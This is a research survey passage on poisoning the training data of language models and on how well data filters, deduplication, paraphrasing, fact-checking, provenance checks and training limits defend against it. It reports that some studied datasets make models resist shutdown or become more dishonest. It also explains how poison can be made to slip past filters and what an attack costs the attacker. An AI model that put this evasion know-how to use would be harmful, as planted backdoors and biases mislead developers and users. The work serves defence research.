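With some attacks, the poison examples have low loss rather than high loss. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) examined nine backdoor attacks, mostly known from image classification, and found that the loss on poison examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases, especially with a high poison rate, although an early attack called BadNets was sometimes an exception. A visible mark that always goes with the same label is easier to learn than the real task. A filter that discards high-loss examples would keep this kind of poison and throw away clean data. Discarding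 low-loss examples instead has to be done early, since after about 20 epochs many clean examples have a low loss too. The developer therefore has to guess when to filter and whether to discard the high-loss or the low-loss examples.

### Improbable wording

A perplexity filter avoids the timing problem by using a separate language model that was not trained on the suspect data. It discards texts that this model predicts poorly, so it works only if the poisoned texts are unusual.

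Filters that look for unusual or low-quality text can catch crude poison but may miss fluent poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), researchers made no attempt to hide the poison they crafted for pretraining data, and a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports that biased answers planted in instruction-tuning data had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the clean answers, so a filter that removes the least predictable texts would have removed clean answers first.

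*Thought-Transfer* (2026) planted poison in worked reasoning, the step-by-step text that some models learn to write before an answer. When the filter's threshold was low enough to catch 15% of the poison, the filter also flagged 18% of the clean examples, which is slightly worse than chance. This weakness is unlikely to go away, because attackers can now have a language model write their poison, and such text tends to be easy for another language model to predict.

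ONION, an older defence, applies the same idea to single words by deleting those that make a text less predictable. It can remove an odd trigger like "cf", but when the trigger is a writing style, there is no odd word to delete. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION against a backdoor triggered by questions in the style of the Bible, and the attack still succeeded 93–99% of the time. Across all the attacks they tried, ONION also lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 points because it deleted useful words.

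### Outliers in a model's representations

Other filters compare the embeddings of examples. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text, and similar texts have similar embeddings. These filters look for examples that lie far from the rest or form a separate group, so they can catch poison only if it differs from clean data in a way that the embeddings capture.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poison examples into 5,040 clean mathematics problems. The poison was meant to make the finished model reveal questions that other people had contributed. They ran each of three anomaly detectors on the instructions, on the responses, and on both together, and set each to flag 2% of the examples. They also had a language model judge the quality of every example.

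The best detector caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were in fact poison. These two numbers are called recall and precision, and researchers often combine them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect filter would score 1, and the score here was 0.378. Five of the ten set-ups caught no poison, and the language model caught about 4%. Many of the poisoned entries were requests in one fixed form, asking for a question on a given topic, so someone who knew what to look for could have found them with a text search. The detectors were meant to flag unusual data, and a request for a mathematics question is not unusual in a collection of mathematics questions.

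Poisoned data isn't necessarily easier to detect when there is more of it. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures, a method that looks for outliers along the main directions in which the embeddings vary. The poisoned code contained no explicit trigger. Even when 20% of the data was poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.34.

Zhao and colleagues report much better results with a filter that examines gradients instead of embeddings. For each training example, they calculate the gradient for the model's output layer, which is a large matrix, and split it into independent directions of change. They take the 16 strongest directions and work out the share of their total strength that belongs to each, *p₁* to *p₁₆*. The score measures how evenly the strength is spread:

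score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) ÷ log 16

The score is 0 if the whole gradient points in one direction and 1 if all 16 directions are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poison example has to teach both the task and the link between the trigger and the planted output. The poison example's gradient should therefore be more spread out. The program automatically sets the threshold at the dip between the low-scoring and high-scoring groups.

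Zhao and colleagues tested their filter against four backdoor attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, with a poison rate of 10%. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 50–99.5% of the time. The filter removed every poison example in all 16 cases, and the success rate fell to zero. It also caught all the poison at rates from 1% to 90%. An older filter that sorts examples into clusters caught nearly all the poison at the 10% rate too, but roughly half to four-fifths of what it flagged was clean. Zhao and colleagues' filter was more precise on three of the datasets. On the fourth, more than 40% of the examples it flagged were clean, and these made up nearly a tenth of all the clean data.

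These results show that filtering can work very well when poisoned examples differ sharply from clean ones. All four attacks planted the same output, an invitation to click on a malicious link, at the end of an answer to an ordinary question. Few clean examples would produce a similar gradient. A false founding year differs much less from normal text, and the experiment included no such poison. It also covered only fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for pretraining.

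### Near-duplicates

Developers routinely remove repeated text from web data. According to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often. Deduplication also stops an attacker who posts the same paragraph on thousands of pages, but only if the copies are similar enough for the program to match them.

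Deduplication never catches every copy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that models trained on deduplicated text still memorised some passages that had been very common in the original data, probably because a method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes has to miss some near-copies. Attackers can also easily reword their copies, which may let them avoid the filter altogether while keeping most of the effect. *Merlin* (2026) cites a result by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that inexact copies add about 80% as much to memorisation as exact ones.

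Some opponents of AI already run tools that generate new text for every visit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl for the output of such tools. The archive held 14 pages from a tool called Poison Fountain, all different. It also held 179 pages from a blogger's home-made tool, but only 55 were distinct because the tool reused a small pool of texts. Deduplication would remove most of the blogger's pages but none of Poison Fountain's.

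### What ordinary data preparation removes

Developers prepare web text for training whether or not they suspect an attack, and Graf and colleagues measured how much poison this removes. They considered an attacker who posts comments under web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they took stored copies of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and replaced any comments with poisoned exchanges averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the copies with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open collection of training text.

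| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page takes comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| **All stages** | **0.13%** |

Text extraction removes menus and similar page elements, and sometimes comments. The next three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, and a subsequent check for duplicate documents made no difference.

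The filters removed 94.5% of planted comments, but the poison itself had little effect on whether a page passed. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. The filters assess a page as a whole, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the text around it. This also explains why the researchers gained little when they had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds to get past the filters.

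An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents and picks pages at random would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Most attempts would fail immediately because the page takes no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues consider 100,000 to 1 million pages within reach of automated commenting.

The real number is probably higher, since many sites have moderators or block automated posts. In a larger sample, only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the overall rate would fall to about 0.03%. Company pipelines may also differ from Dolma 3. Advertisements don't give the attacker a route into the data, because they load only when a browser runs the page's code. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages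 and found no readable advertising text.

Zhang and colleagues tested poison from Poison Fountain, which was already online. Website owners can use it to feed AI crawlers text and code that look normal but contain errors. The researchers collected 2,000 of its outputs, checked 322 by hand, and found a false fact, a misused programming function or some other defect in 68% of those. They then ran all 2,000 through four public recipes for preparing training data, one for code and three for text.

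The code recipe passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Among the hand-checked code files, 66.5% had a defect before filtering, as did 65.2% of those that passed. The recipe checks things like line length and duplication, not whether the program works.

The text recipes passed 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text. The strictest recipe removed nearly all of the poison, but it also removed 99.8% of genuine technical documentation. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, caused 97.2% of the removals. Most of the poison was written as technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed genuine documentation even more often.

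Small formatting changes can matter more than content. Zhang and colleagues also built pages of machine-generated nonsense, and 91.9% of them passed one of the recipes. When they removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed. Quality classifiers that learn from examples were no better at spotting errors. One that rates educational value gave the Poison Fountain text a slightly higher average score than real web text from a curated collection.

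The researchers did not train a model on this material, so they can't tell whether it does harm. The code result also assumes that someone uploads the code to public repositories. To test poison with a known effect, they ran the data from three published attacks through the same recipes. This data passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the rates for the clean originals.

### Rewriting the data

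Some developers try to improve their training data by having a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which could also destroy poison. Graf and colleagues tested this by planting four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | Pages on which it survived |
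|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A trigger before a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, so it removed random characters, which have no meaning, and most triggers. Even when the trigger was removed, the harmful answer remained 70% of the time, so paraphrasing can break a backdoor and still leave its content in the data.

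Rewriting would therefore seriously hinder the 250-document gibberish attack. At a survival rate of 1.2%, the attacker would need about 21,000 documents to get 250 through. For a false claim in plain language, the survival rate is 65.3%, so the attacker would need only about 380. Rewriting may even help such a claim by turning a clumsy comment into encyclopedia-style prose.

### The clean data that a filter discards

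Poison is so rare in pretraining data that even an accurate filter flags mostly clean documents. Suppose that an attacker has planted 250 documents in a collection of 100 million, and that a filter catches 90% of poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. It catches 225 poison documents and flags about 1 million clean ones. In general,

clean documents lost per poison document caught = (false-alarm rate ÷ catch rate) × (clean documents ÷ poison documents)

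which here gives (0.01 ÷ 0.9) × 400,000, or about 4,400. In Wan and colleagues' dataset, where one example in 51 was poison, the same filter would lose about one clean example for every two poison examples it caught. A filter that looks excellent in a fine-tuning experiment can thus be nearly useless for identifying poison in a web crawl.

Checking a million flagged documents by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The developer would have to delete them all unread, and would probably never learn whether there had been an attack.

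Losing 1% of the clean documents may still be acceptable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that one standard recipe keeps 13% of the text in Common Crawl and a stricter one keeps 2.1%. A further 1% loss is small by comparison, but the flagged documents would not be a random sample, and losing unusual examples can reduce accuracy more than losing the same number of random ones.

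Mohri and colleagues also give developers a reason to filter less. They trained models of different sizes on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text. Even pages with their words in random order could help. The researchers estimate that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, reaching the point where unfiltered text works better would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They did not test deliberate poison, and they note that false text that looks like good text could still do harm.

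If developers dropped their filters, they would also lose the accidental protection that Graf and colleagues measured. The share of pages on which a planted comment reaches the training data would rise 18-fold, from 0.13% to about 2.4%.

### What a filter costs the attacker

In the example with 100 million documents, 25 poison documents remain after filtering. Even 100 had no robust effect in the gibberish experiment, so the filter would stop an attacker who planted exactly 250.

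An attacker who expects the filter would plant more. If an attack needs a roughly fixed number of documents, the number to plant is

documents to plant = documents needed ÷ (1 − catch rate)

If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 2,500 to get 250 through, ten times as many as without the filter. At 99%, the attacker would have to plant 25,000.

Whether ten times the work deters an attacker depends on how they insert the malicious text. Someone who edits Wikipedia articles by hand just before a snapshot could hardly make 2,500 malicious edits without volunteers noticing. For someone who posts comments with a program, adding the same filter to ordinary data preparation would raise the number of comments needed from about 6,300 to 63,000. Posting that many would take more computer time and give moderators more chances to spot the campaign, but the attack would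 still be possible.

The calculation also assumes that every poison document has the same, independent 10% chance of getting through, but documents made by the same method tend to pass or fail together. A filter may catch 90% of poison on average because it catches all of nine kinds and none of the tenth. The tools for preparing open datasets are public, so an attacker can run them in advance and use only the kind that passes. The filter hinders that attacker only until they find a method that passes.

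## Poison that looks like clean data

A filter that examines one example at a time can detect poison only if the example contains something that clean data lacks. Some researchers argue that certain poison contains nothing of this kind, so no such filter can remove it. They reason that a planted example may have no visible sign of poisoning, that the harm may come from many examples acting together, and that a planted pattern may be identical to one that occurs naturally.

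A filter that can't tell poison from clean data would do no better than random deletion, so removing 90% of the poison would also remove 90% of the clean data.

### False sentences that read like true ones

The false sentence "Nvidia was founded in 1990" has the same grammar, length and style as the true sentence, which gives the year as 1993. Clean-label poisoned examples are even harder to detect, because their answers are correct and a perfect fact-checker would pass them.

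A language model used as a filter may know the right year, so it can sometimes detect a false sentence that has no surface signs. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that models can use prior knowledge to correct explicit medical errors, but can fail to correct false claims that exploit the ambiguity of a diagnosis.

### Examples that do harm only together

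Attackers can also design poison to pass the filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked simple linear classifiers protected by five filters. Two removed examples far from their class average. The other three removed examples with a high loss, examples outside the main directions of variation, and examples far from their nearest neighbours. Poison placed in tight clusters defeats the nearest-neighbour filter, because every poison example then has close neighbours. For most of the other filters, the researchers searched for the most damaging poison that stayed within the filters' thresholds.

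With 3% poison, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on spam detection and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. None of the older attacks tested got past the filters. The filters also protected some datasets well. One of the new attacks raised the error on dog and fish photographs only from 1% to 8%, and it barely affected handwritten digits. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, which a real attacker seldom would. Still, the results show how a filter that works on random errors can fail on poison. Random errors are independent of each other, but an attacker can coordinate the poison examples.

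People do little better when they can read a whole dataset. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that resemble ordinary training data for assistants but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. They showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to pick the behaviour each one caused from a list of eight. In 63% of trials, the researchers picked a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours.

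A frontier language model scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", a behaviour that two-thirds of the datasets caused. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the model scored 57%, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing. So automated screening has some promise. The side effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

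Such effects also occur by accident. According to Ye and colleagues, a dataset of business skills used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from unrelated data, supports the second premise. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists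 and may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested what carries the preference by replacing every number in the training lists with a random draw that matched how often the teacher used each number. In three variants of a small Pythia model, this synthetic data produced 40–92% of the original effect. The signal was a slight excess of certain numbers across thousands of lists, so no single list could reveal the preference. In four OLMo models, however, only 5–36% of the effect remained, so number frequencies are not always the main carrier.

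Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of just a small add-on, as the LoRA method does. It also depended on context. In one setting, a student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) used in training. Without that prompt, the rate was 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

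Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the parameters. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, training data or architectures, but it was much weaker. Among the Pythia students that scored above every control, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student started as the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. Lists of numbers would therefore be a poor way for an outsider to poison a model without knowing which model will train on them.

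Kim and Choi (2026) showed in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a trait can also pass to a student model through scores rather than text, when a judge model scores the student's answers during reinforcement learning. A filter that checks only the answers would miss the trait.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect with ordinary instructions and short answers, such as "A software intermediary" in reply to a request to explain what an API is. The poison gave models a liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and the effect passed readily between different models. The main student models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, and later tests added Gemma 4, Llama and Qwen models.

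The researchers tried eleven defences on the data, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Two filters compared word frequencies, and two used a language model as a judge. In each pair, one version used no information about the attack and the other used detailed information. Another defence paraphrased every answer. Four more looked for outliers or clusters in embeddings, and the last was a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison.

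The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, after training on the defended data, named the attacker's target when asked for its favourite leader, religion and so on. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version of the data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
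| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures (outliers in embeddings) | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The word-frequency filters and the judges caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples. The simpler word-frequency filter flagged 4.1–5.1% of them and 3.6% of clean examples, which is little better than chance. The same kinds of filter caught every example of a conventional backdoor with an odd trigger word.

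Paraphrasing more than halved the poison's effect on GPT-4.1 Mini for three of the four targets, though it worked less well on the full GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from even the strongest defences marginal, which is too pessimistic about paraphrasing. Each rate comes from only about 50 questions, so small differences between rates are unreliable.

The main datasets consisted entirely of poison, so methods that look for a suspicious minority had no clean majority to compare it with. Their failure here is therefore weak evidence about how they would perform on a mixed dataset. Mixing in clean data also weakened the attack. Its strength depended on the poison rate, and 2,000 poison examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In the 250-document result, by contrast, the count mattered. The danger is therefore greatest when a developer takes a whole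 dataset from one untrusted source, and smaller when a few planted pages enter a web crawl.

A defender who knows an attack in detail can still filter out some other kinds of hidden poison. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue that checking examples one at a time is fundamentally limited, because an attack can consist entirely of harmless-looking examples. When Draganov and colleagues reconstructed two such attacks and gave a judge the secret code, it removed every encoded example and no clean ones. By contrast, a full description of Phantom Transfer barely helped to filter out its poison.

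### Reading the dataset as a whole

A defender can also examine all the examples together. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) do this in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* with a method called SALVE. It searches for a system prompt that makes a model predict the data as well as possible, without changing the model's parameters as ordinary training would.

If a teacher wrote the data under a hidden prompt, the expected loss of any candidate prompt is

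expected loss = entropy of the teacher's answers + divergence between the teacher's predictions and the model's

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second is never negative and is zero when the candidate produces the teacher's predictions exactly. With enough data and the same underlying model, the best prompt is therefore the hidden one. SALVE can only approximate this prompt, but on data from teachers with a favourite animal, 18 of its 20 recovered prompts named the animal. It even found the trait in datasets that had little effect on the student.

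It also worked on 25,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better, that the researchers had selected from real preference data to encourage flattery or malice. For almost every model tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt describing the trait, while random selections from the same data produced generic prompts.

So the second premise is a much weaker objection to examining the dataset as a whole than to examining examples separately. But one prompt may describe only the most obvious features of a dataset. In a web crawl, a few hundred planted pages would hardly affect the best prompt. Even when SALVE reveals a trait, the developer still doesn't know which examples to delete and may have to reject the whole dataset.

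### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer who can't find the poison can't safely rely on adding clean data either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues used subliminal learning to plant a backdoor that made a model answer in German. The poison consisted only of lists of numbers for a user called Michael, written by a teacher model with instructions to answer in German. On a Qwen model, 5,000 of these lists alone had no effect. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

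The likely reason is that the poison alone leaves two explanations open. The German teacher's influence could belong to the task of continuing numbers or to the name Michael. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which is present in every example and involves much more text than the name. Clean lists show the same task without that influence, so the model has to attribute it to the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

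L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, *nₚ* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 for these constants, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples (q = 1) raises L to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

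Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. Replacing half lowered their rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the instruction responses. Removing the names from every example eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. A small image classifier trained on mislabelled digits with a white patch applied the wrong label to 9.8% of other digits with the patch. After the researchers added correctly labelled digits without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

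A developer who trains a test model on a suspicious dataset alone may therefore approve data that becomes harmful in the final mixture. The test should include the clean data that will be mixed with the suspicious data. Removing names, templates and other signs of a particular source may also be safer than adding matching examples, but Clarke and colleagues have not tested this as a general defence.

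Clean data probably won't strengthen a planted fact that has no trigger, because true pages about the same fact give the model no separate cue to link to the false version. This may also explain why dilution weakened the trigger-free version of Phantom Transfer. In most of their language-model experiments, Clarke and colleagues trained small add-ons to two small models, so the effect of clean data in pretraining is still an open question.

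### A planted trigger or a natural pattern

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make the main argument for the third premise in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct label "cat". A classifier trained on the altered data tended to label other pictures with a hat as "cat". Clean ImageNet contains a similar pattern that nobody planted, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most of the planted backdoors it examined.

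Two identical datasets could contain many cats in hats, one because an attacker added the hats and the other because the cats' owners did. A detector that has only the data to go on must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one. The same problem arises with a forum full of praise for a company, because the praise could come from satisfied customers or from the company's marketing department.

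Every filter therefore needs an assumption about the attack or the clean data. Embedding filters assume that poisoned and clean examples separate. Defenders may also assume that a trigger is small, or that learning the poison doesn't help a model with clean examples, though this last assumption may not hold for clean-label poison. Some defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but they assume that the patterns a model needs appear in more examples than an attacker can plant. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because many useful patterns are rare. Long-tail facts are one example.

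They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data. Let *g(k)* be the model's average performance on examples with a given pattern after training on exactly *k* other examples that contain it. Then

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

An effective backdoor takes the model from failure to success on triggered inputs within a limited number of poison examples, so *g* must rise steeply somewhere.

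The researchers tested a detector based on this idea against eight attacks on a small image collection. The attacks had reduced accuracy on triggered images to between 11% and 76%. Removing the most suspicious 10% of examples (20% in one case) and retraining raised it to 83–85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.6 to 3.3 points. But the method required training 100,000 models for each attack, which is infeasible for large language models. In one case it also failed at first, because half of the poison already produced the full effect.

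The assumption is also doubtful for planted facts. A model can learn a true but obscure fact from a few documents, just as it can learn a false one. A detector that looks for the strongest pattern might therefore discard the only pages on a small town's history.

### Checking the facts

The indistinguishability argument applies to detectors that use only the training data. A filter that also checks a reference work can reject a page that gives Nvidia's founding year as 1990 when the correct year is 1993, however ordinary the page looks.

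Human fact-checkers can cover only a tiny part of a web corpus. The ClaimReview project collects the work of hundreds of fact-checking organisations. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) drew 236,954 checked claims from it, mostly newsworthy ones. *AICC* (2025) describes a web corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens, which would contain 73 billion checkable claims if there were one per 100 tokens. At five minutes per claim, checking them all would take one person working full time about three million years.

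Automated checking is much cheaper. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, a language model could read the corpus for $730,000. Looking up every claim in an outside source would cost about $73 million at a tenth of a cent per search. A large developer might pay for this, especially if it checked only medicine or another sensitive field.

Accuracy is a greater obstacle. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) reports that Alber and colleagues' medical database, which they used to check finished answers, caught 91.9% of harmful content with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless. The share of false alarms would be far higher in a web crawl, where planted claims are much rarer. The filter would also have to recognise fiction, satire and pages that quote a false claim to refute it.

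Rare facts are harder to check because reference works often omit them, and Peng and colleagues found that they are also the easiest to poison. A filter that accepts unlisted claims lets the poison through, but if it rejects them all, the model can learn little beyond the reference work.

New facts create a similar problem. *A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that static data curation works poorly when facts change. A checker with last year's information may reject a true report of an election result and has no basis for judging a false report of a recent merger. Using a language model as the checker doesn't solve this, because its knowledge also has a cut-off date and may come from the same poisoned pages.

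A truth filter also can't stop poison that contains no false claims. Clean-label examples, lists of numbers and the short answers in Phantom Transfer would all pass.

### Checking the source

Provenance rules filter documents by where they came from, so developers can use them to exclude such poison without understanding how it works. Developers already use simple versions, such as the lists of blocked web addresses in the AICC pipeline. A block list can remove a known propaganda network, but the operator can move to new domains, which then have to be added to the list.

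Cryptographic hashes give a stronger guarantee against a narrower problem, content swapped after a dataset is published. Carlini and colleagues call this protection perfect, provided that people check the hashes. They examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two face-image collections and found that only one script per collection checked hashes, and one of those two required the user to run a separate program. A hash also can't help if the page was already poisoned when the publisher recorded the hash.

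Allowing only trusted publishers blocks many more attacks, but it removes most of the web from the training set, including small sites that may be the only source for a local or recent fact. A trusted site may also contain untrusted text. Wikipedia accepts edits from strangers, and newspapers publish readers' comments, so approving whole domains would still admit planted passages. It would be better to record who wrote each passage and when, but few web pages provide that information in a form that a crawler can verify.

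Tracking provenance is more practical in post-training, where datasets are smaller and a developer can require suppliers to document how they produced them. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining these records with checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model. But data from a trustworthy source can still be harmful. The business-skills dataset used for Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, though no attacker was involved.

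## Limiting what a model can learn, and the cost in accuracy

Some poison will get past every check on the data, but a developer can still try to make the model learn less from it. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, proposed three ways: restrict how training can change the parameters, make fewer passes through the data, or lower the learning rate, which is the step size in the gradient formula. Each reduces the model's capacity, meaning how much it can learn from its data. The approach depends on poison being rare, because a model usually learns rare patterns later than common ones. But a lot of true and useful information is rare too, so these limits can also keep the model from learning it.

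### Why a model learns poison late

A pattern that appears in many examples influences almost every gradient step, while a planted pattern influences only a few. Suppose that each time a model trains on a pattern, it closes 1% of the remaining gap between its prediction and what the example teaches. If 500 examples share an ordinary pattern and 10 share a planted one, after two epochs the model has closed almost the whole gap for the ordinary pattern, but only 18% of it for the planted one (1 − 0.99²⁰). After ten epochs, it has closed 63% of the gap for the planted pattern, so most of the damage happens after most of the ordinary learning.

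Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews. Each poisoned review contained one of four meaningless trigger words, such as "cf". Accuracy on clean reviews rose first, and the attack's success rate rose later. The researchers also plotted the model's internal representations of the reviews. Early in training, negative reviews with a trigger lay among the ordinary negative reviews. After more training, they formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word.

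Models don't always learn the ordinary task before the poison. *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which studied mostly image-based attacks, found that models learned poison faster than clean data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining, since a pretrained model already has most of what it needs for the ordinary task. When they tested this on a pretrained image classifier at a low learning rate, it learned the ordinary task before it learned a small trigger patch. But when the trigger was a pattern blended over the whole image, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate helped. How soon a model learns a planted pattern evidently depends on how conspicuous the pattern is, as well as how rare it is.

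If the explanation is right, these defences suit fine-tuning better than pretraining, where the model starts with no earlier training to help it learn the ordinary task. Developers also tend to use most pretraining text only once or a few times, so they can't cut many epochs without giving up text. In the gibberish experiment with 250 documents, the backdoor appeared after each model had seen a similar number of poison documents. Stopping pretraining halfway would halve the number a model sees, but an attacker could compensate by planting twice as many.

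### Fewer epochs and a lower learning rate

Wan and colleagues tested shorter training and a lower learning rate on their 3-billion-parameter model, using the data with 100 dirty-label James Bond examples. After the usual ten epochs, the model misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned Bond. When they stopped after two epochs, it misclassified 21.4%, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 4.5 points lower. When they kept the ten epochs but made the learning rate ten times smaller, it misclassified 29.9%, and its accuracy was 8.0 points lower.

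Stopping early was therefore better in both respects. This is a little surprising because, in the simple calculation above, ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate have about the same effect as one epoch at the full rate, so the lower rate should have limited the poison's effect more than stopping after two epochs at the full rate. One possible reason is that the misclassification rate counts every negative text that the model labels positive, whatever the cause, and a model that has barely learned the task will make some of these mistakes without any poison. The difference could also be chance, since the results of this attack varied between training runs.

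A developer who wants to stop training early may not be able to tell when to stop. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the attack gained most of its strength between the third and sixth epochs, but they could measure this only because they knew the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only ordinary accuracy. In the experiment, that was 4.5 points higher after ten epochs than after two, which is normally a good reason to keep training.

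Zhu and colleagues' results on film reviews show how much the benefit depends on the trigger. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, with accuracy on clean reviews in brackets.

| Limit on training | Trigger: an inserted sentence | Trigger: Bible-like style |
|---|---|---|
| 15 epochs | 100% (94.6%) | 87.3% (94.3%) |
| 2 epochs | 87.0% (93.0%) | 72.2% (94.0%) |
| 1 epoch | 35.2% (90.8%) | 61.8% (93.8%) |
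| 10 epochs, learning rate 0.00002 | 100% (94.8%) | 86.2% (94.2%) |
| 10 epochs, learning rate 0.0000005 | 60.8% (91.6%) | 42.2% (91.8%) |

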